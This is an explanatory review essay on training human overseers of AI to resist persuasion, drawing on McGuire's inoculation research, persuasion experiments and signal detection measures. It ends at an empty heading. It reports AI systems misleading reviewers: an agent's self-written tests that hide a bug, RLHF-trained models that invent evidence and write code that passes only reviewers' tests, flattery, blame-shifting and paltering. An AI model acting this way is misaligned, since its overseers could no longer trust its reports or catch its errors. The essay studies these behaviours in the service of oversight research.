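# Inoculating human overseers against persuasive tactics from AI systems

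## What inoculation is and why it is proposed for AI overseers

Psychological inoculation trains people to resist persuasion before they encounter it. A trainer warns people that someone will try to change their minds, shows them a weak version of the argument or trick they are likely to face, and explains what is wrong with it. The name comes from vaccination. The social psychologist William McGuire developed the theory at the University of Illinois in 1961. Researchers have since revived it as a defence against online misinformation, usually called prebunking. They have tested it mostly on members of the public judging headlines and social media posts.

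A newer idea is to give similar training to AI overseers, the people who look at what an AI system has produced and decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. Overseers sometimes approve bad work because it looks convincing, and training in resisting persuasion might help prevent this. But McGuire designed his method to protect beliefs people already hold, so it is less suited to overseers, who have to judge new work.

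### One review task

Suppose a company's billing program overcharges some customers by a cent, and a developer asks an AI coding agent to fix it. The agent produces a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague must approve before it goes live. In a tidy description of the forty changed lines, the agent reports that it found the cause in the rounding function and fixed it, and that all twelve tests pass. The agent wrote those tests itself, and none of them covers refunds, which the program now calculates incorrectly.

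Every item in that description is true, but the description makes approval of the faulty fix more likely, just as it would for a sound one. A persuasive tactic is a feature of an output that raises acceptance whether or not the output is correct, and it need not be intentional. An answer about a 300-page contract can persuade in the same way if it gives an exact quotation and a page number, which look like signs of careful reading, but misses an amendment forty pages later that cancels the quoted clause.

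An overseer can deal with a clumsy error in a few minutes, but a convincing one gets through, and a customer may be the next person to find it. Checking does not always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The research made participants more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Besides confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself.

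It is harder to tell how much damage this does in ordinary code review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place, so training human reviewers would not help with most of these changes.

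*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, looked for defects that lenient reviewers might have let through. Developers opened a bug fix within seven days of an AI-labelled change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened new-feature requests 4.8 points more often, so they were mostly busier. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring, but the measure only counts bugs that the same developer noticed and repaired within two weeks, and a silent error in refunds could easily take longer to surface.

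### McGuire's theory, step by step

McGuire wanted to know why undisputed beliefs are so easy to overturn. He argued that people avoid arguments against what they already think. When everyone around them agrees, they never hear an objection or work out a reply. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment. Giving them more reasons for the belief does little good, because people who think a belief is obvious see no use for the reasons.

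Inoculation starts with threat, the realisation that one's belief is open to attack. Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era*, describe threat less as fear than as a motivation to protect a position that now looks vulnerable. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* treats threat as a threshold that a message has to cross to trigger resistance, so adding more threat beyond that point does not seem to help.

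Next, the trainer makes a weakened attack on the belief, using arguments strong enough to provoke a defence but too weak to persuade. A refutation of those arguments then gives people material for a reply and a model of how to build one. After that, people practise counterarguing for themselves, thinking up answers and further reasons for their view that they can use against the full-strength attack.

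In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested this on 168 Illinois students. He chose cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that the students had probably never heard anyone attack them. These were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, see a doctor once a year and have a yearly chest X-ray, and that penicillin has greatly benefited mankind. The students thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking, and underlined the key clause in each paragraph they read.

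Those texts ran to about 600 words each. A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief. A refutational defence named two arguments against it and rebutted them, for example the argument that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities. The attack then developed two counterarguments in full. For some students these were the arguments they had just seen refuted, and for others they were new. Afterwards the students rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. These are the average ratings when the defence came before the attack:

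| Defence | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Agreement with an undefended belief fell by 2.5 points after an attack. Refutation prevented nearly all of that loss when the attack reused the refuted arguments, but none when the arguments were new. Students who had read both kinds of defence resisted both attacks about equally well. Refutation alone had protected against new arguments in two earlier experiments, where the attack came two days or a week later. McGuire guessed that people need time to build defences of their own.

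The "no attack" column shows that students were surest of their belief after reading the supportive text and least sure after reading the refutational text. Yet the supportive text gave them almost no protection, while the refutational text protected them well, at least against arguments they had seen. Trainees' confidence at the end of a session is therefore a poor measure of whether the training worked. McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack, and it worked about as well as it did beforehand. The experiment therefore does not show that acting in advance is better, though he suspected that fitting everything into one two-hour session had hidden any effect of the order.

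*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) replicated the basic effect. It repeated the first inoculation experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, with 679 Dutch students. The study used one old truism, about antibiotics, and one new one, about investing in education, and left two to seven days between the treatment and the attack on the belief. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated students and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments.

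The effect was real but modest. After the attack, the inoculated group scored 11.51 on a 15-point scale, and the untreated group scored 10.91. On antibiotics alone, the advantage over no treatment was not significant.

### A belief to defend and a verdict to reach

McGuire's students arrived with a belief, and he counted the treatment a success if they kept it. An overseer who opens the billing change has no existing view of the rounding function to protect. The overseer's job is to approve good changes and reject bad ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell correct items from incorrect ones discernment, and they distinguish it from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject everything. An overseer who merely became harder to persuade would reject more good code as well as more bad code, and a researcher who measured only resistance would count that as a success.

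If overseers do bring a belief to the task, it may be one that an inoculation should not protect, let alone strengthen. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very competent, because they doubt anyone would pay them to evaluate it otherwise.

Inoculation can have some effect on people who do not already hold the belief it defends. Compton and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Wood with 558 people who supported, opposed or had no settled view on agricultural biotechnology. After reading an attack on the technology, inoculated people in all three groups viewed it more favourably than people who had not been inoculated. But the inoculation message steered everyone towards the same conclusion, and Compton and colleagues acknowledge the argument that this is simply two-sided persuasion. Training for overseers cannot steer them towards a single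 conclusion, because some AI outputs deserve approval and others do not.

The closest thing to a truism in review work is probably the rule that overseers should check before they approve. Overseers would readily agree with it, and few have heard anyone argue against it. Every polished output could then be seen as a small attack on the rule, because it makes checking look unnecessary. This is a sensible way to apply the theory, but McGuire's experiments don't directly support it. He expected different results for beliefs that people know to be controversial. He also thought it risky to generalize beyond the one kind of attack he had used, an authoritative-sounding text that people had to read. An agent that answers an overseer's follow-up questions is quite different from such a text.

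### Kinds of inoculation, with examples from AI review

Researchers classify inoculation by what it refutes. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, calls it issue-based when it refutes a single false claim or story. For the billing change, an issue-based message might read: "The agent may blame the currency library for the missing cent, but the library rounds correctly. The fault is in our discount code."

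Technique-based inoculation targets a method of misleading people that is used in many different claims. A version for code review might read: "Agents often point to passing tests. This change passes twelve tests, but the agent wrote all of them and none covers a refund. Passing tests show that the code works as expected in the cases they cover, so look for cases they leave out."

Overseers would nearly always need technique-based inoculation, because a trainer who already knew which false claim was coming could correct it without any training. Unfortunately, this kind also departs furthest from McGuire's treatment. Fransen and colleagues argue that his treatment works by strengthening what people believe about a topic, and that teaching them to spot manipulation is a different process. They add that someone can know a message is misleading and still be influenced by it.

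The technique-based approach also has evidence behind it. Compton and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Cook and colleagues explained the fake-expert tactic to participants without mentioning the climate petition they were about to see. The explanation neutralised the petition's polarising effect.

Trecek King (2023) adds source-based inoculation, which exposes a source as not credible. In AI review, this might be a note that a certain model has invented legal citations before. The note would help an overseer decide what to check first. It would not help distinguish that model's good answers from its bad ones, and it could easily lead the overseer to reject them all.

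Inoculation can also be passive or active. In the passive form, people receive the refutation ready-made. For example, the overseer checking answers about a contract reads a page that sets out a confident answer, the clause it quotes and the amendment that cancels the clause. In the active form, people produce the material themselves. A trainer might give the overseer the contract and ask them to write the most convincing wrong answer they can, then a note exposing it. The online game Bad News, whose players pose as producers of fake news, is also active. McGuire expected the active form to protect people better. Compton and colleagues regard the question as open, and Fransen and colleagues note that the reading and writing versions in the first experiment gave the same results.

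Plain forewarning is only a notice, such as "This assistant may try to persuade you to approve a faulty change", with no example, refutation or practice. *Vaccination against misinformation* treats the warning as necessary but not sufficient for inoculation. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, a meta-analysis of forewarning experiments, report that earlier reviews disagreed. A synthesis of 12 studies had found that warnings make people harder to persuade, while other reviewers thought that warnings about a message's topic and position could make people either more resistant or more susceptible.

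One experiment gives a rough idea of how much refutation adds to a warning. In 2017 van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues showed 2,167 people a debunked petition that claims scientists do not agree about human-caused global warming. Some participants first read a short warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics. Others read the warning plus a detailed rebuttal, which mentioned that the signatories included Spice Girls and Star Wars characters. Compton and colleagues report a protective effect of 0.33 standard deviations for the warning alone and 0.75 for the warning with the rebuttal.

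However, even the short version told people that 97% of climate scientists agree. The equivalent in code review would be telling the overseer the right answer, so a warning alone would probably work less well there than the experiment suggests.

### The proposal in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) argues explicitly for inoculating people against misleading AI. He is writing about AI users in general, but the central skill in his course is an overseer's skill. For each output, learners decide whether to accept it, verify it independently or escalate it to a human expert.

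Komissarov starts from an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. He reasons that if people enjoy this kind of distortion, telling them about it will not be enough.

He proposes a cycle of three phases. Learners start out enthusiastic, impressed by the AI and not on guard against it. Then the AI makes an error that affects them personally, such as inventing a citation in work they have handed in, and their embarrassment serves as the threat in McGuire's theory. This experience leads them to develop calibrated trust, relying on the AI for some tasks and checking it on others.

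Komissarov acknowledges that his approach differs from McGuire's. In his account, the AI does not intend to manipulate anyone, and its outputs mislead because training has optimised them for approval. The learner is acquiring a new ability rather than protecting an existing attitude. He suspects that learning this ability takes far longer than the 90-second videos and short games that researchers use against misinformation.

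The paper describes a programming course that 57 students took in autumn 2025, not a trial. The course had no control group and no validated measure of the students' judgement before or after. Komissarov acknowledges these limits and adds that he may have selectively noticed cases that suited his theory.

In one anecdote, a student let an AI design a whole application and accepted its suggestions without review. In a live demonstration, the code compiled but silently produced wrong results, which the student called "humiliating". The student later accepted AI code only for single functions, and designed the architecture and wrote the integration tests without AI. In another anecdote, a student asked an AI about a statistical method and got warm praise, but a classmate immediately spotted a fundamental error in the design. The student who had been praised began asking the AI what was wrong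 with an approach before asking whether it was any good.

These stories are good examples of learning to review, but doubtful examples of inoculation. Nobody had weakened the failure in the demonstration or refuted it in advance. The student found out that the code was wrong because it broke in front of people. This is ground-truth feedback, which means learning after a judgement whether the thing judged was correct. Such feedback would explain the change in behaviour at least as well as inoculation would.

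Komissarov also claims, based on inoculation research, that instruction alone cannot replace the experience of being fooled. McGuire's results do not support this, since his most successful treatment was reading a page or two of text.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) offers a looser version of the proposal. It presents JudgeGPT, a platform on which people judge whether content is authentic and whether a machine wrote it, and suggests that repeated exposure to AI-generated content may itself inoculate them. Exposure alone leaves out the refutation, which produced the resistance in the 1961 work.

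Komissarov argues that a proper test would randomly assign people to inoculation, ordinary instruction or nothing, and measure their trust with a validated measure. It would also observe later how they actually use AI, and check whether protection extends to kinds of distortion the course didn't cover.

### Six assumptions

The argument for inoculating overseers needs all of the following to be true, and each could fail while the others hold.

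1. AI outputs mislead by recognisable tactics. Some clearly do, as with the twelve tests that avoid refunds. But a wrong date in a plain sentence uses no tactic at all, and training in tactics gives an overseer nothing to notice there.

2. Recognising a tactic improves verdicts. By definition a persuasive tactic can accompany correct work as well as incorrect work, so spotting one does not settle whether to approve. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending chatbot users against manipulation, cites experiments in which people got better at identifying emotional manipulation and no better at telling true from false, unless they also received a reminder to think about accuracy.

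3. This holds when the persuader is an AI. *AI Watchdog* observes that the evidence comes mainly from static media. A conversation with an AI mixes helpful turns with misleading ones, and the user has to act while it is still going on.

4. Protection transfers to tactics that the training did not cover. New models may mislead in new ways, and McGuire's refutational defence did nothing against new arguments when the attack followed at once.

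5. It lasts. Overseers work for months or years after a training session. McGuire measured his effect within two hours, and Fransen and colleagues measured theirs within a week.

6. It works on experts. Both of those experiments used students. A senior engineer or a contract lawyer knows far more about the material, which might make the training more effective, or leave it with nothing to add.

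## How AI outputs persuade the people who check them

Technique-based training works on tactics that a trainer can point out in the text. Overseers who have been shown what flattery looks like can notice it in a new output without knowing whether that output is correct. Flattery is a marked tactic, meaning one that can be recognized from the wording. An unmarked tactic, such as leaving out a relevant test or clause, can't be found by rereading the output because the problem is in what is missing.

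Here are seven ways in which the faulty billing fix might win approval, with invented examples:

| Tactic | What the agent might write | Visible marker |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | "Every hour of delay cheats loyal customers." | Outrage, urgency |
| False dichotomy | "We either merge this now or keep overcharging people." | Only two options, though the overseer could also ask for more tests |
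| Flattery | "Only a very careful reviewer would ask about rounding." | Praise for the reader |
| Claimed authority | "Bank auditors use this method." | Appeal to an expert or a standard |
| Selective true facts | "All twelve tests pass." | None |
| Fluent but flawed argument | "Rounding each line loses a cent, so the program now rounds only the total." | None, unless the reader knows that refunds work line by line |
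| Source that is usually right | "Fixed." (The agent's last thirty fixes were sound.) | None |

The last row only loosely fits the definition of a tactic, since a good record belongs to the agent and not to any one output. But a good record makes overseers more likely to accept the bad fix, just as it does with the good ones.

For inoculation to help much, marked tactics have to be common and account for a good part of the persuasion. There is decent evidence that they are common.

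### Marked tactics in a real review task

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers, including Kate Kellogg and Steven Randazzo, logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

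When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the recommendation. After more questions, its replies included claims to credibility, further arguments and a friendlier tone. Some replies blamed the consultant: "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data."

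This is about the best case for inoculation anyone has found. The tactics recur, they appear while someone is checking the AI's work, and a trainer could quickly collect examples. The researchers recommend training employees to recognise the tactics, although Walsh reports no trial of such training. They also recommend checking facts outside the chat window, which would help even with tactics that have no obvious signs.

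However, a model would also defend a correct answer, and a good analyst asked for justification would also send statistics. Only the flattery and blame-shifting look out of place in a correct reply.

The surface features of AI writing are also unreliable warning signs of persuasion. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It also used more long words, agreed with people more often and exchanged more pleasantries. Much of this was GPT-4's usual style, so an overseer who treated it as a warning sign would flag nearly every output.

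Fallacies are also common enough to justify training overseers to spot them. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports fallacies in about one in six conversational turns. But the rate was similar for humans and AI models, so fallacies are unlikely to explain any persuasive advantage AI has.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

In the largest experiments comparing the two approaches, models told to supply facts persuaded more people than models told to use a rhetorical technique. This suggests that marked tactics don't account for most of the persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible.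 Others called for storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), deep canvassing (drawing people out about their experiences), or facts and evidence.

The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the message to the individual added less than a point.

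The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. The correlation across the eight instructions was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so it could be much weaker.

Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible.

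Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed in its replies. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Before these limits, it had used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for such words did not shrink its advantage. Training overseers to distrust overconfident language would therefore miss most of what made these models persuasive.

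People in the 2026 experiments were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

Persuading with a large number of facts is a borderline case. Anyone can see that an answer is long, and a trainer could teach overseers that making many claims does not mean the claims have been checked. But each false claim looks like the true ones around it, and a thorough, correct answer also contains many facts. It is also unclear how far the result applies to review work, because the participants were giving opinions on public policy and had no duty to verify anything, whereas an overseer reviewing code can run it.

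### Misleading people with true statements

Opinions on policy cannot be scored as right or wrong, so they cannot show whether correct conclusions have an advantage in persuasion. Conspiracy theories are easier to score. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

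In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not significant for either version, so on average the model was about as good at moving people away from the truth as towards it. Debunking did produce large shifts more often in the first experiment, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

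In the third experiment, which matters most for overseers, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Debunking worked about as well as before. Promoting the conspiracy still raised belief by 4.6 points, but this effect was much weaker than before, partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations.

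Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims together so they seem to imply a third. Models also paltered without the accuracy instruction. In the first two experiments, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, respectively.

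"All twelve tests pass" works in the same way. An overseer who checks that statement may even feel more confident as a result. Costello and colleagues say that paltering could threaten human oversight.

Two other results suggest remedies that do not involve training the reader. After the first experiment, a second AI conversation rebutted the specific false claims that participants had heard, and their belief fell below its starting level. This kind of rebuttal requires someone to know which claims are false. In a final experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracies effectively when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it had been told to convince, so developers can evidently prevent much of this persuasion.

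### How training can make wrong answers convincing

Costello's models misled people because researchers had told them to, but the billing agent had no such instruction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether a model could become misleading without being told to.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Training adjusts the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. Developers want correct outputs, but the ratings only reflect what looked correct to a rater with limited time. If raters miss an error, a wrong answer scores as well as a right one. When right answers are hard to produce, the model can score higher by making its wrong answers look better.

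Wen and colleagues tested two small models, one on each of two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answers. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the second, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

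The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first and last rows show rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, while the models barely improved at the tasks. The reviewers worked at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

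RLHF changed the outputs mostly by removing signs that they were wrong. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it defended wrong answers with fragments of the passage that seemed to support them or with invented evidence that sounded relevant. One evaluator responded to a fabricated quotation about the economics of publishing, full of figures in the billions, with "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

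After training, the model's programs became harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs now passed them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a reviewer tried. This is less surprising given that training on this task rewarded passing the two simplest tests.

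These results suggest a problem with any training that teaches overseers to look for markers. If overseers learn to reject outputs with a certain feature, and developers train the next model on their verdicts, that model will tend to drop the feature whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

### The dispute over the 2024 result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the question-answering half of the experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

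The cause was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), though the passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left the model unable to work out the answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the story, so it could judge an argument only by how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

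They corrected only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how reviewers would have judged the corrected model's remaining errors. They found milder cut-offs in the programming task but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. They accept the general point that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

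*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team defends the cut-offs as common among developers who lack computing power, and says that hiding the story from the reward model imitated human raters, who have no time to check long documents.

The critics' argument is stronger. A model that cannot see the story can only learn to sound right, so the 24-point rise is not a good estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. The experiment still shows what can happen when a task is beyond the model and the rater cannot check the answer, as happens in real work. The programming result is better supported. Real reviewers also accepted the misleading outputs, whatever produced them.

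### When the assistant is usually right

A model can persuade people of a wrong answer without being trained to persuade, if they have good reason to trust the model. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments in which participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% that participants would have scored by copying all of the model's answers.

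Participants moved towards the model's answer about half as far when it was wrong as when it was right (0.80 against 1.51 on a log-odds scale). In 72 cases, a participant correctly answered a question that the model had got wrong beforehand. In 40 of these, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from separate questions, or both. However, contradictions were among the signs that had disappeared from the trained model's arguments in Wen's experiment, and Recchia and colleagues expect the method to fail against models that stay consistent.

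Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This did not raise overall accuracy, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong. That finding is exploratory, but it is encouraging for inoculation, which also shows people an argument and a reply to it.

The second experiment, in which research made people more confident even in wrong answers, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions and about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of the freelancers also received an AI-written list of things to check, but it did not help. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to settle much, but not seeing the AI's answer does not seem to have lowered their scores.

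Earlier work was more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they led to a right answer and 5.6 when they led to a wrong one. The gap was wider in a replication, at 3.6 and 5.8 turns.

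Their explanation is that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A team that works this way outperforms either member alone without anyone catching an error, and its advantage shrinks as models get better at the questions people can answer. The turn counts alone can't prove this explanation, because harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in the reading questions, where people and the model had likewise done better together. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that the 2022 participants were good at judging the model's arguments.

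Reliability is particularly awkward to inoculate against. A warning that made the participants in the first experiment equally suspicious of every answer would have cast doubt on three correct answers for each wrong one.

### Why people argue back less with an AI

McGuire's method relies on people arguing back when they face a real attempt to persuade them. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) reports studies with S. Jung which suggest that people argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine.

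Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, with a language model that always argued against their starting view. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others believed they were talking to an AI chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

Pilot studies suggested that people thought arguing with AI was pointless. Participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was hard-coded or that it could not really hold an opinion.

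This is a problem for inoculation because the training only supplies arguments, which people still have to use. The threat stage should motivate them to defend their own position. But Tomaino's participants lacked a different motive, the hope of changing the other side's mind, and a warning about manipulation would not restore it. Fast replies may add to the problem. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid replies may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the AI's claims and argue against them.

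The effect might be weaker in code review, where objecting has an obvious purpose because the agent normally revises its work in response. An overseer who suspects a bug can also write a test for refunds instead of trying to convince the agent. Testing is probably the better habit to teach, since GPT-4 responded with more persuasion when the Boston consultants argued with it.

### What inoculation could reach

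Inoculation could in principle cover every marked tactic in the table, since each one is visible in the wording. GPT-4's replies to the Boston consultants would make good training material. The benefit may be small, though, because most of AI's persuasive power in the experiments was attributed to the quantity of information.

Training can partly help overseers deal with selective facts and long runs of claims. No single sentence reveals the problem, but the omissions follow patterns that a trainer can turn into questions, such as which cases the tests skip, or whether anything later in the contract changes this clause. These questions show the overseer where to look, but finding, for example, that a billing program is missing a refund test still takes time and knowledge of the program. The overseer would also have to ask the same questions about changes that are sound.

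Inoculation can't help overseers spot a flaw in the substance of a fluent argument, because that takes knowledge of the subject, such as how refunds work. Misplaced trust in a reliable assistant is the hardest case to inoculate against, because the obvious warning is that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes, and Recchia's participants had that warning from the start.

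## Recognising a tactic and reaching the right verdict

A trained overseer who recognises the billing agent's flattery still has to decide whether to approve the change. Psychologists have argued since 2023 about whether inoculation helps people judge news better. Much of the argument is about how to distinguish better judgement from mere suspicion.

### Measuring discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory separates a general increase in rejections from an improvement in judgement. It assumes that the overseer forms an impression of how wrong each output is. Wrong outputs look worse on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks clean. The overseer rejects any output that looks worse than some cut-off. Discernment depends on how far apart the impressions of the two groups are, and response bias depends on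 where the overseer sets the cut-off.

Two proportions are enough to estimate both. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs that the overseer rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. If both groups of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then:

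d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first formula gives discernment, as the distance between the centres of the two curves. An overseer with a d′ of zero can't tell good outputs from bad ones at all. The second gives the criterion, which is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the curves. Here a positive c means that the overseer leans towards accepting, and a negative c means a lean towards rejecting. (News researchers usually count belief in a true headline as the hit, which flips the sign of c but leaves d′ the same.)

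Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 of the wrong ones and also rejects 10% of the 1,900 good ones, which is 190. Then d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. Now suppose that after some training the reviewer catches 75 of the 100. That could have happened in either of two ways:

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Good outputs rejected (of 1,900) | d′ | c |
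|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 190 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 75 | about 370 | 1.53 | 0.09 |
| After training that improves discernment | 75 | 190 | 1.96 | 0.30 |

A trainer who tested the reviewer only on faulty outputs would see the same rise from 60 to 75 in both cases. But if the reviewer has only become more suspicious, they catch 15 more errors and wrongly reject about 180 more good outputs, or twelve for each extra error caught.

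That can be a good trade. If the outputs are drug doses and a rejection just means that a pharmacist takes a second look, catching one wrong dose is worth twelve needless checks. In ordinary code review it would probably be a bad trade, since developers would spend much of their time defending changes that work. Either way, an employer who wants more suspicion can simply ask overseers to reject more when in doubt, so training in tactics is worthwhile only if it improves discernment.

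### The Bad News game

Most of the evidence comes from Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players run a fake news operation for about 15 minutes, choosing which stories to post and trying to gain followers without losing credibility. They earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

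In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned 96 people to play Bad News and 102 to play Tetris. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of the same 18 fake tweets on a seven-point scale. The researchers had written the tweets, so nobody could have seen them before the study. Ratings fell by 0.45 points among Bad News players and 0.09 among Tetris players. The difference is 0.60 standard deviations, which is large for 15 minutes of play.

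Basol and colleagues report that Bad News players also became more confident in their ratings, but only if those ratings had moved in the right direction. Because all 18 tweets were fake, the right direction was always lower. A player who had come to distrust everything would therefore have counted as improved, and any added confidence as justified. Basol and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the game made anyone better at recognising real news.

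### The reanalysis

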